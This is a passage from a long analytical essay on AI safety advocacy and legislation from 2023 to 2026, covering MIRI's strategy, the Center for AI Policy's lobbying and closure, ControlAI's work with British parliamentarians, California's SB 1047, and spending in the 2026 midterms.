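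A LessWrong reader objected that MIRI was giving up on alignment too soon, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to a mistaken idea of absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that idea. Another reader feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to be going well in a few years, whether or not the progress was real. MIRI's side replied that the risk was worth taking for the sake of honesty. One defender of the strategy added that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not believe alignment would come too late.

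Seth Herd pointed out in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that MIRI's estimate of the danger, above 90 per cent, was far higher than that of almost everyone else who had thought seriously about the subject. But people don't need to share that estimate to support a halt, because by Carlsmith's arithmetic even a small reduction in risk can justify a year's delay. MIRI's extreme pessimism matters more for its claim that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown will be enough.

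### From strategy to campaign

MIRI had to build most of its campaign from nothing. At the start of 2024 its communications team had two people, one of whom, Rob Bensinger, had done most of the work alone since 2014. In December MIRI (2024) reported that it had reserves for about two years but was unsure who would fund it after that. It now described a catastrophe on the scale of extinction as "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend research on the most advanced AI.

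Duleba had promised a short book for general readers, with a longer reference online. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argued for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, and for close monitoring of computing power. They suggested that anyone who owned more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 should need international supervision. They set the limit this low because, in their view, nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. A limit that low would require governments to inspect far more places than a rule aimed at a handful of giant data centres.

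FLI's demands had become stronger too. In October 2025 it published a new open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for going ahead. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended after six months unless somebody extended it, whereas the prohibition would last until both conditions were met.

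FLI has also found allies whose main concern is not extinction. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, with particular attention to companion apps. Such work may win support for regulation from people who don't follow the debate about superintelligence, but it could also distract FLI from its original purpose.

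Part of the old argument about warnings continues on LessWrong, where a commenter on *lc's Shortform* in 2026 described a warning shot as "a social construct" and "not just a technical incident". On this view, whether an accident changes policy depends partly on whether people are ready to explain it, and a community that waits for an unmistakable warning may fail to recognise one.

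## Two tests of direct advocacy: the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI

While MIRI was planning its new strategy, two smaller groups were asking legislators for laws. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress from June 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, began campaigning among British parliamentarians at the end of 2024. Both did what Flynn had advised against in 2017, and they produced some of the first evidence of how legislators respond to direct warnings about AI.

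### Two months in Washington

CAIP grew partly out of one person's experiment in talking to congressional staffers. In the spring of 2023 Akash, who worked on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, was designing a licensing scheme for advanced AI and wondered what policymakers would think of it. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, recounts that the vast majority of the AI governance people Akash asked had never talked to a staffer. Most of them thought such meetings were important but confusing, several were enthusiastic, and one fairly prominent person asked Akash not to go.

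Akash went anyway, with the Center's approval, and sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. The email led to 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. Akash had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most were grateful to meet someone who could tell them what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. A few introduced Akash to a total of two members of Congress.

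Their interest rarely turned into plans. Many staffers seemed worried about extinction and were glad that somebody else was dealing with it. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Akash counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about the danger and were in a position to help pass a law.

Even the friendly reception should be discounted somewhat. Akash pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind and would not tell a visitor that he had wasted their time. He had also mentioned loss of control as only one of a longer list of dangers, so the staffers were mostly reacting to milder concerns than the one that worried the safety community. In a later LessWrong comment, he put more emphasis on explaining sudden jumps in AI's abilities and thought people were now more willing to hear about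 them.

Many staffers asked whether Akash had draft legislation, and Akash did not. This counts against the advice to hold proposals back until the strategy was clear, because officials who were willing to listen had nothing to work with. One commenter knew of an AI safety person who had been doing well in government but quit to do research because the governance community had nothing to ask the government for. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, the community lost at least one well-placed official because of Flynn's plan to place people first and give them proposals later.

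### CAIP's bill

CAIP began that June with four volunteers who had no political experience. Akash helped with its early draft legislation. Jason Green-Lowe later became executive director. He was a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases and had been a rationalist and effective altruist for 15 years. CAIP chose 501(c)(4) status, which let it lobby much more freely than a charity like MIRI, but American donors could not take a tax deduction for their gifts.

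The Center for AI Policy was small. Green-Lowe put its minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. It reached its full size of ten people only in January 2025, and had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

In April 2024 CAIP published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to hire private auditors, and a small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. The office would have special powers to recruit technical experts, since ordinary government salaries are far below what AI companies pay. If a developer and a user jointly caused a catastrophe, both would be liable, so a developer could not escape liability by blaming a business partner with no money. Private groups could sue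 only over damage of at least $1 billion. The bill would also require chip wholesalers to report large sales, and would give the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on the auditors and less on officials, to appeal more to Republicans.

Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause. When he or his colleagues mentioned banning research on superintelligence, staffers gave them "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about compulsory audits, staffers invited them back to meet more senior people. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible, because the government had no list of the country's data centres and would otherwise need months to find out whom to stop.

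### What 406 meetings achieved

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, an average of about 50 a quarter. Green-Lowe wrote that it met with most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, so he must have meant a fairly small group, or else the pace had risen a lot by the end.

Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to bills they were drafting, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe would not name them because that would break Washington's confidentiality rules, so outsiders cannot check how much the changes mattered. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen other bills and was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check who their customers are. In 2025,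 several offices invited CAIP to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

Staffers listened, asked for advice and sometimes took it, which does not fit the belief that officials are beyond help. But CAIP did not get a law passed, and Congress as a whole shifted very little. Congress spent much of two years producing two non-binding reports on AI in which, according to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes dismissing such risks as unproven. He blamed wars, leadership struggles and an election for Congress's failure to pass much legislation in that period. That reasonably explains the lack of bills, but not the content of the reports, which Congress did finish.

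Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass his bill soon. He wanted staffers to know it well enough to turn to it after a disaster, much as Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis. He thought the safety movement had already wasted one such opportunity in the spring of 2023. CAIP closed before it could test his plan.

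### Why CAIP closed

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour Zoom calls, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but one hour raising that person's salary. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month.

Green-Lowe had unsuccessfully asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and several others for funding. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had better uses for the money, some said politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, and some said other people had advised them against CAIP. MIRI is unlikely to have objected to politics itself, since it had made policy its priority the year before.

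His readers suggested other motives. A government relations professional thought hostile press coverage of donors, such as Politico's, might have scared some of them away. Another reader suspected that funders who had invested in AI companies, or had close ties to investors, would avoid anyone who might slow those companies down. But this reader was not confident that this explained CAIP's trouble, and mentioned Jaan Tallinn as an exception, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and had helped fund CAIP.

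The funders' side of the story comes mostly from a former CAIP employee who wrote about the closure. The employee at first believed that funders were broadly against advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world replied that the main problem was CAIP itself, and they partly persuaded the employee. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Nobody the employee consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

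The employee still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Funders worried that a mediocre group would use up the time officials have for AI safety. In response, the employee cited Representative Bill Foster, who toured an exhibition that CAIP organised for student groups in February 2025 and then went to other AI safety events. Funders also worried that lobbying could make AI a partisan issue or lock in a bad law for decades. The employee found this more persuasive, and rightly, because a good reception from staffers doesn't show that a bill is wise.

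Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is larger than CAIP and also works on AI's present harms. So it may have doubted CAIP's management, or thought its proposals too ambitious, without objecting to lobbying in general.

### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's appeal for money was the first of seven posts collected in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. His main complaint in the series was that the safety community employed too many researchers and too few advocates.

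To show this, he went through the websites of American AI governance organisations and sorted their staff by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and CAIP's own staff, who were about to lose their jobs. He estimated that the ratio would still be almost three to one even if every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy.

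Green-Lowe compared the field to a building site. If a thousand people are building houses, it makes sense for one to work full-time as a surveyor because this helps the others build faster, but if there are only two people, both should be putting up walls. He thought much of AI governance research was even further removed from advocacy than surveying is from building. A paper that classifies types of risk might help someone comment on a policy, which might help someone else draft a bill, which an advocate might then show to a legislator. With fewer than 60 advocates in the country, this process would usually stop before it reached Congress.

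Green-Lowe's count depends heavily on his judgement about who belongs in which group, and he did not publish the list. Such judgements can vary widely. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one person judged that 34 per cent of a sample of LessWrong's AI posts were clearly about governance, while another, going by the titles, estimated 12 to 15 per cent. But Green-Lowe's ratio would have to be very wrong for advocates to outnumber researchers. The former employee's rough estimate of spending is consistent with this, putting direct advocacy at less than 3 per cent of AI safety money, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent.

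The building-site analogy is a weaker part of the argument. Builders already know that they want houses, but Muehlhauser had worried that advocates might get a harmful law passed, in which case adding more advocates would make things worse. Green-Lowe replied in a later post that this caution was out of date. The United States had almost no binding safety rules for AI developers, and he thought it clearly better for a company to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar system. He estimated that his bill would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

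This answer works well for audits but less well for stricter measures, whose side effects are harder to predict. Some technical researchers also support it. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an EA Forum post, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now sees about 40 fairly easy precautions that would remove much of the risk but doubts that companies have the time or appetite for many of them, which more research would do little to change.

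Green-Lowe also blamed the funders' staff. He thought they were mostly academics who undervalued political work and judged grants informally, without written criteria. A week before publishing his last post, he sent it to the five largest funders. Several people corrected details, but he wrote that none of this changed his main point. With clearer criteria, CAIP might have learned why it was failing. That would not necessarily have saved it, since a funder could list "experienced management" as a criterion and still reject CAIP.

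Nobody in this dispute had much evidence about how well lobbying works, so hardly anyone could supply the proof that some funders demanded before paying for advocacy. *Talking to Congress*, which drew on ten discussions with current and former congressional staff and about 50 hours of research, found little direct evidence on whether legislators respond when constituents contact them.

### ControlAI in Westminster

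ControlAI at first asked for less than the Center for AI Policy had, and got more people to agree. It wrote to parliamentarians it did not know, offered to brief them about superintelligence and invited them to sign a short statement. By an early count, 60 meetings had produced 20 signatories. That one-in-three rate surprised people in AI safety, many of whom had assumed that politicians would avoid anyone who talked about extinction.

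ControlAI's campaign gained its hundredth supporter among UK lawmakers in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an EA Forum analysis that relied partly on information from ControlAI's staff. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI gained their support through more than 160 meetings and relied almost entirely on cold approaches.

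That is roughly three signatures for every four meetings, far better than the early rate. Some people may have signed long after their first meeting, and each new name made it safer for the next person to sign. A meeting can also include several parliamentarians, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Neither rate counts the people who ignored the letter. Those who agree to spend an hour discussing superintelligence are probably more worried or more curious than their colleagues. About 46 MPs is also only 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

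The statement was also easy to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems. MPs who signed it were therefore asking the government to do what it had already promised. CAIP had made a much larger request of congressional offices, asking them to oppose some of the world's richest companies over a particular bill.

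Some supporters have since done more. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. British regulators already have guidance that the ability to interrupt an AI system is vital, but the House of Lords Library describes the principles behind it as non-statutory, so the amendment would have added a legal power. More than ten MPs from several parties backed the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. That is about a quarter of the MPs who had signed the statement, though ControlAI may not have asked all of them.

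Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and elsewhere. It was a private member's bill, meaning that it came from an individual MP rather than the government. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. A government bill would have had a far better chance, and ControlAI had given the prime minister's office its own full draft of an AI bill.

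*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed 2026) reported that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the effort there to have AI recognised as a threat to national security. People who feared a race had wanted to avoid this kind of language, but Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports ControlAI, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban (Browne 2026).

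ControlAI has taken the same approach abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. These are the group's own figures, and they measure effort and access better than influence. Miotti also wrote that ControlAI's work had led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark testified. He said his staff describe the danger to lawmakers "without mincing words". CAIP had found that the bluntest request ended meetings in Washington, so the American briefings will be a harder test of this method than the British ones.

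### An attempt in 2018

Both campaigns began after ChatGPT had made AI famous. Akash doubted that staffers would have agreed to so many meetings on any other subject, and both groups could cite warnings from scientists that did not exist in 2017. One commenter on Akash's account, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, had been among the first to go to Washington over AI safety, in 2018. They had done badly there, which they blamed on being "socially-inept", and later moved to foreign policy.

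The commenter thought Akash had been too impressed by friendly staffers and had left out the committees and especially their chairs, on whom the commenter said everything in Congress depends. The commenter argued that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet. Those members' staff, the commenter said, spend the day making visitors feel heard, partly to keep them from noticing how little influence the office has. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important to anyone promoting a particular bill, since a chair can stop it from reaching a vote.

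If the commenter is right, many of CAIP's 406 meetings could have made no difference. Green-Lowe's best reply is that legislative directors and committee lawyers often contacted CAIP for advice, which they didn't need to do to be polite.

The 2018 attempt is poor evidence that lobbying would have failed then, because the commenter blamed their own manner rather than the subject. Akash recalled that before GPT-4, many people believed that anyone who talked to policymakers about extinction would look crazy. Akash could not tell how true this had been, and hardly anyone had checked. It took Akash two months and a mass email to find out how staffers would react in 2023. Somebody could have run the same trial in 2017 with little effort, though perhaps with far fewer replies. Anyone worried about an AI race would have objected even to that. But the commenter had heard people describe congressional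 staffers as having a "goldfish memory", and in 2017 they would probably have soon forgotten a single briefing about superintelligence.

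## What the early restraint cost and what it saved

One forgotten briefing would have changed little. The larger dispute is about what a serious political campaign would have achieved if the safety community had started one in about 2015. Critics and defenders of the restraint are both comparing what happened with what they think such a campaign would have done.

### The case that waiting was expensive

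In the spring of 2026, Transformer argued that by working behind the scenes, the safety community had left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, said Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turned up would shape the law. Some insiders had similar regrets. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained most about the community's overly theoretical arguments and its insularity.

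It is hard to say who would have joined a coalition in 2018, though. The people McCoy wants to recruit are angry about data centres, lost jobs and AI-generated sexual images, and few of them had these complaints before ChatGPT. The public backlash against AI also grew without much help from the safety community. By waiting, the community may have lost influence over what that backlash is about. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

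The lack of drafted bills was a clearer loss, because congressional staffers asked for legislation in 2023 and their visitors had none. Some parts of a bill written in 2018 would have gone out of date, but probably not most of it. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Utah's HB 286, which covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hardly anyone in 2018 would have known to pick that number, but a lawyer could have written the other main provisions at almost any time. They would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

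Critics of the restraint also say that opponents organised first, which is true of elections. The first big AI super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) was Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and was funded by OpenAI's president and the company's investors. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a rival network, Public First, started months later to counter it. The order was different in state legislatures. In California, safety advocates had got a major bill through both houses a year before Leading the Future launched.

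Finally, critics point out that governments began competing over AI anyway. The community's silence may still have delayed the race, but nobody has produced evidence that officials in 2015 would have responded to a warning by racing.

### The case that waiting was worth it

One argument for the restraint is that it preserved the community's credibility until 2023. Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement, thinks AI safety's strongest assets are the standing of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. If he is right, a clumsy campaign in 2018 might have left fewer scientists willing to sign the 2023 statement on extinction. But Hinton and Bengio owed their standing to decades of research rather than to the safety community's restraint, and the Future of Life Institute had been publishing open letters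 since 2015 without being shunned.

Waiting may also have prevented some bad laws. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, aimed mainly at unfair automated decisions. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important requirements for safety and testing. Colorado took only two years to undo much of its law, so the mistakes in an early law are less permanent than Flynn feared in 2017, but unfortunately the good provisions are less permanent too.

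The restraint might also have kept AI out of party politics for longer. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote might not have been so lopsided if voters had associated AI with one party since 2018. However, the moratorium's opponents included unions and child safety groups, whose views had little to do with the safety community's restraint.

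Staying out of politics most obviously saved people's time. Very few people worked on AI safety in 2017, so each one who became a lobbyist would have meant one fewer researcher. The time saved looks less valuable now that MIRI considers the research programme it started that year largely a failure.

### Judging past decisions

Blaming MIRI for this in 2017 would be unfair, because nobody knew then how the research would turn out. People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People he told about a particular outcome rated it as more likely than those who read the same account without learning the result.

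Hindsight can bias both critics and defenders of the restraint. Critics know that ChatGPT arrived in 2022, that a few large companies built the leading systems, and that staffers were friendly to visitors, but all of this was uncertain in 2017. The quiet years can also look like good planning to defenders, who know that famous people later signed the extinction statement.

Predictions from the time are more useful, because the people who made them did not know what would happen. In 2017 klevanoff predicted that governments would make AI policy whether or not the strategists were ready, and that those who advised early would have more influence. Flynn predicted that the community might have only a short time to mobilise. Both were largely right, which suggests that a person in 2017 could have seen the case for preparing bills and training advocates without foreseeing ChatGPT.

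Some evidence could still help decide between the two sides. If warnings cause races, government records from before 2018 should show officials citing the safety community when they requested AI funding, but many of those records are still secret. If an early start builds influence, other causes that the same people took up early should have fared better. The Future of Life Institute began campaigning against autonomous weapons in 2015, and eight years later there was still no binding global ban. That counts against the idea that starting early helps much, though armies wanted those weapons and would have resisted a ban whenever the campaign began.

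American state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. A researcher could also compare states to see whether those where advocates arrived early passed better laws or just saw stronger opposition. But advocates go first to the states where they expect a welcome, so those states might have passed good laws without them.

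### Ngo on power and resistance

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) gave a general reason to expect political work to provoke opposition. Ngo, who was then at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants. He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe and doubt that anyone else will act in time.

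Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they look at who would gain power and resist them. Ngo thought this was sensible, because people often invent fine arguments for serving themselves. His examples of the resulting backlash included hostile journalism about the community, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and a movement in favour of faster, open AI development. He expected the struggle to get harder as more people realised the value of controlling AI, because some of them would be extremely good at winning such contests.

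Ngo's argument is often relevant to lobbying, but it applies at least as well to the quiet strategy the community had preferred. Placing allies in government and paying their salaries is a clearer case of seeking power than publishing an open letter. His remedies included informing the public and finding ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also wanted the community to worry less about whether decision-makers already cared about AI risk and more about whether they were competent. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is your job to make sure everything goes well, because this belief tempts people to control others, and each failure then makes more control seem necessary.

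Some resistance is simply financial, since a company that would have to pay for audits has a reason to oppose them even if the person proposing them has no power and wants none. A LessWrong reviewer later gave Ngo's post a score of zero, arguing that American politics turns almost any prominent issue into a partisan one, so advocates must choose between attention and consensus however cooperative they are. If the reviewer is right, the early restraint could only have postponed partisan division, and more modest behaviour now would not prevent it.

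*pragmatisation the way forward* is a LessWrong reply to a different argument of Ngo's, about the community's norms. It recommends working with money and power instead of hoping that better norms will be enough.

Public campaigning also carries a risk of inciting violence, which Ngo did not list. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer pointed out that decades of climate campaigning had not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggested that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is plausible, but a single attack is poor evidence of whether campaigning encourages violence or prevents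 it.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of whether safety advocates could get a law passed to prevent catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write plans for preventing disasters and submit them to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, despite strong opposition from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

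Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". Newsom may have had other reasons, such as the companies' opposition, but the problem he raised was real. A limit based on computing power ignores what a model can do, so it will miss some dangerous models.

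The veto did some of the damage that cautious people had predicted. The bill mobilised opponents and became the test of allegiance that Leicht described. But the defeat did not end efforts to regulate AI. One of the bill's sponsors, who had an interest in defending it, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that it had "inspired a national movement". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California probably got a law on catastrophic AI risks sooner than if Wiener had waited for a perfect bill, though it lacks the stronger liability provisions of his first one.

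### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides then began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had opposed hostile candidates in 2024 and supported friendly ones in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

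Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. He lost in June. The table uses the figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's total from the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
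| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Other counts of the Bores race differ somewhat. Sledge used federal records and arrived at $21.3 million for the two networks together.

In *The Flood*, published the month after the primary, Leicht used the race to argue that concentrated political money is self-defeating. If all the safety money flows through a few similar groups, opponents can easily identify those groups, raise money against them, and cancel out their spending with much less of their own. The race fits this argument, since Leading the Future spent about half as much as Public First and got the result it wanted. But Leicht also considered the winner, Micah Lasher, the presumptive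 nominee from the start, so the money may not have affected the outcome. He added that the fight scared other politicians away from AI, which is a more worrying effect for people who want legislation.

The backlash hurt the industry's network too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given Leading the Future $25 million in 2026, but he withdrew a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's role in the Bores race. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again. Industry therefore faces resistance to power-seeking just as safety advocates do, and Ngo had said the same about big companies.

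By November both networks had largely stopped backing candidates in competitive races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the industry's largest late campaign spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though two linked committees had spent $4.8 million on her. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI committees together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

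Safety advocates had more to celebrate. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But Democrats had an excellent year generally and won both chambers. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relayed a report that Public First did better with Democratic candidates, while several Republicans it supported lost. Leading the Future's high success rate is equally uninformative, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

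The election is better evidence about voters than about money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Candidates who attacked the industry mostly talked about jobs, electricity and powerful billionaires, although Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech. Someone who favoured waiting could say that the public turned against AI without the safety community's advocacy, but someone who regretted it could answer that the public's concerns were different from the community's.

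### Allies and parties

Safety advocates disagree about how involved in politics they should be. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, compares advocates who take up other causes to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform. People would reasonably wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay argues that advocates have to take positions on licensing and treaties but should keep quiet about everything else. According to the essay, climate campaigners started with a message that should have appealed to everyone, but fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting it as left-wing, and the campaigners helped them by taking up other left-wing causes.

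One reader thought the community had made the opposite mistake by being "allergic to the left". As a result, the reader argued, people worried about AI never learned the left's suspicion of commercial motives, and many took jobs at the companies they feared. The reader called this one of the community's biggest missed chances. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which would make it an awkward ally in a campaign against superintelligence, and listed Republicans who were worried about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

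McCoy and Leicht disagree about whether AI safety advocates should ally with people who have immediate complaints. McCoy thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money without such allies. Leicht thinks they limit what advocates can accept, and his example is a draft bill that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June 2026. The bill would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in return, blocked many state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked her bill to school shootings but did not discuss its safety rules.

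Leicht thought the safety groups were betting that time was on their side and a better offer would come. So far they seem to have been right about the offer. After the election Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and added audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new bill is better for safety advocates but may be less likely to become law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Donald Trump can veto whatever they pass.

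Doug Fiefia's experience in Utah suggests that the parties have not yet settled their positions on AI. Fiefia, a Republican, wrote an AI bill, HB 286, that passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 Trump's White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator and won the primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He now plans to reintroduce the bill. His platform covered much more than AI, so the margin doesn't measure support for safety rules, but opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning a Republican primary.

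### How governments have done so far

By December 2026 there was more evidence for judging the old prediction that governments would handle AI incompetently. Four years after ChatGPT, Congress had still not passed a general law on advanced AI. The American government also contradicted itself. Licensing records published in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Leicht called the administration's approach "erratic", by turns draconian and indifferent.

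Trump's order of 29 September is a good example of a government rewarding the appearance of action. It tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it changes no statute and places no duties on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. For now, the new term means the same as the old one, so officials must describe any AI with a word that safety researchers reserved for machines far cleverer than people.

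Other governments have done more. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, although it has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Illinois has an audit law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the CCIA had asked him to veto it. More than two dozen members of Congress from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions. These examples count against the claim that officials cannot understand the subject or resist the industry, but they don't show that a government can stop a company from building a dangerous system.

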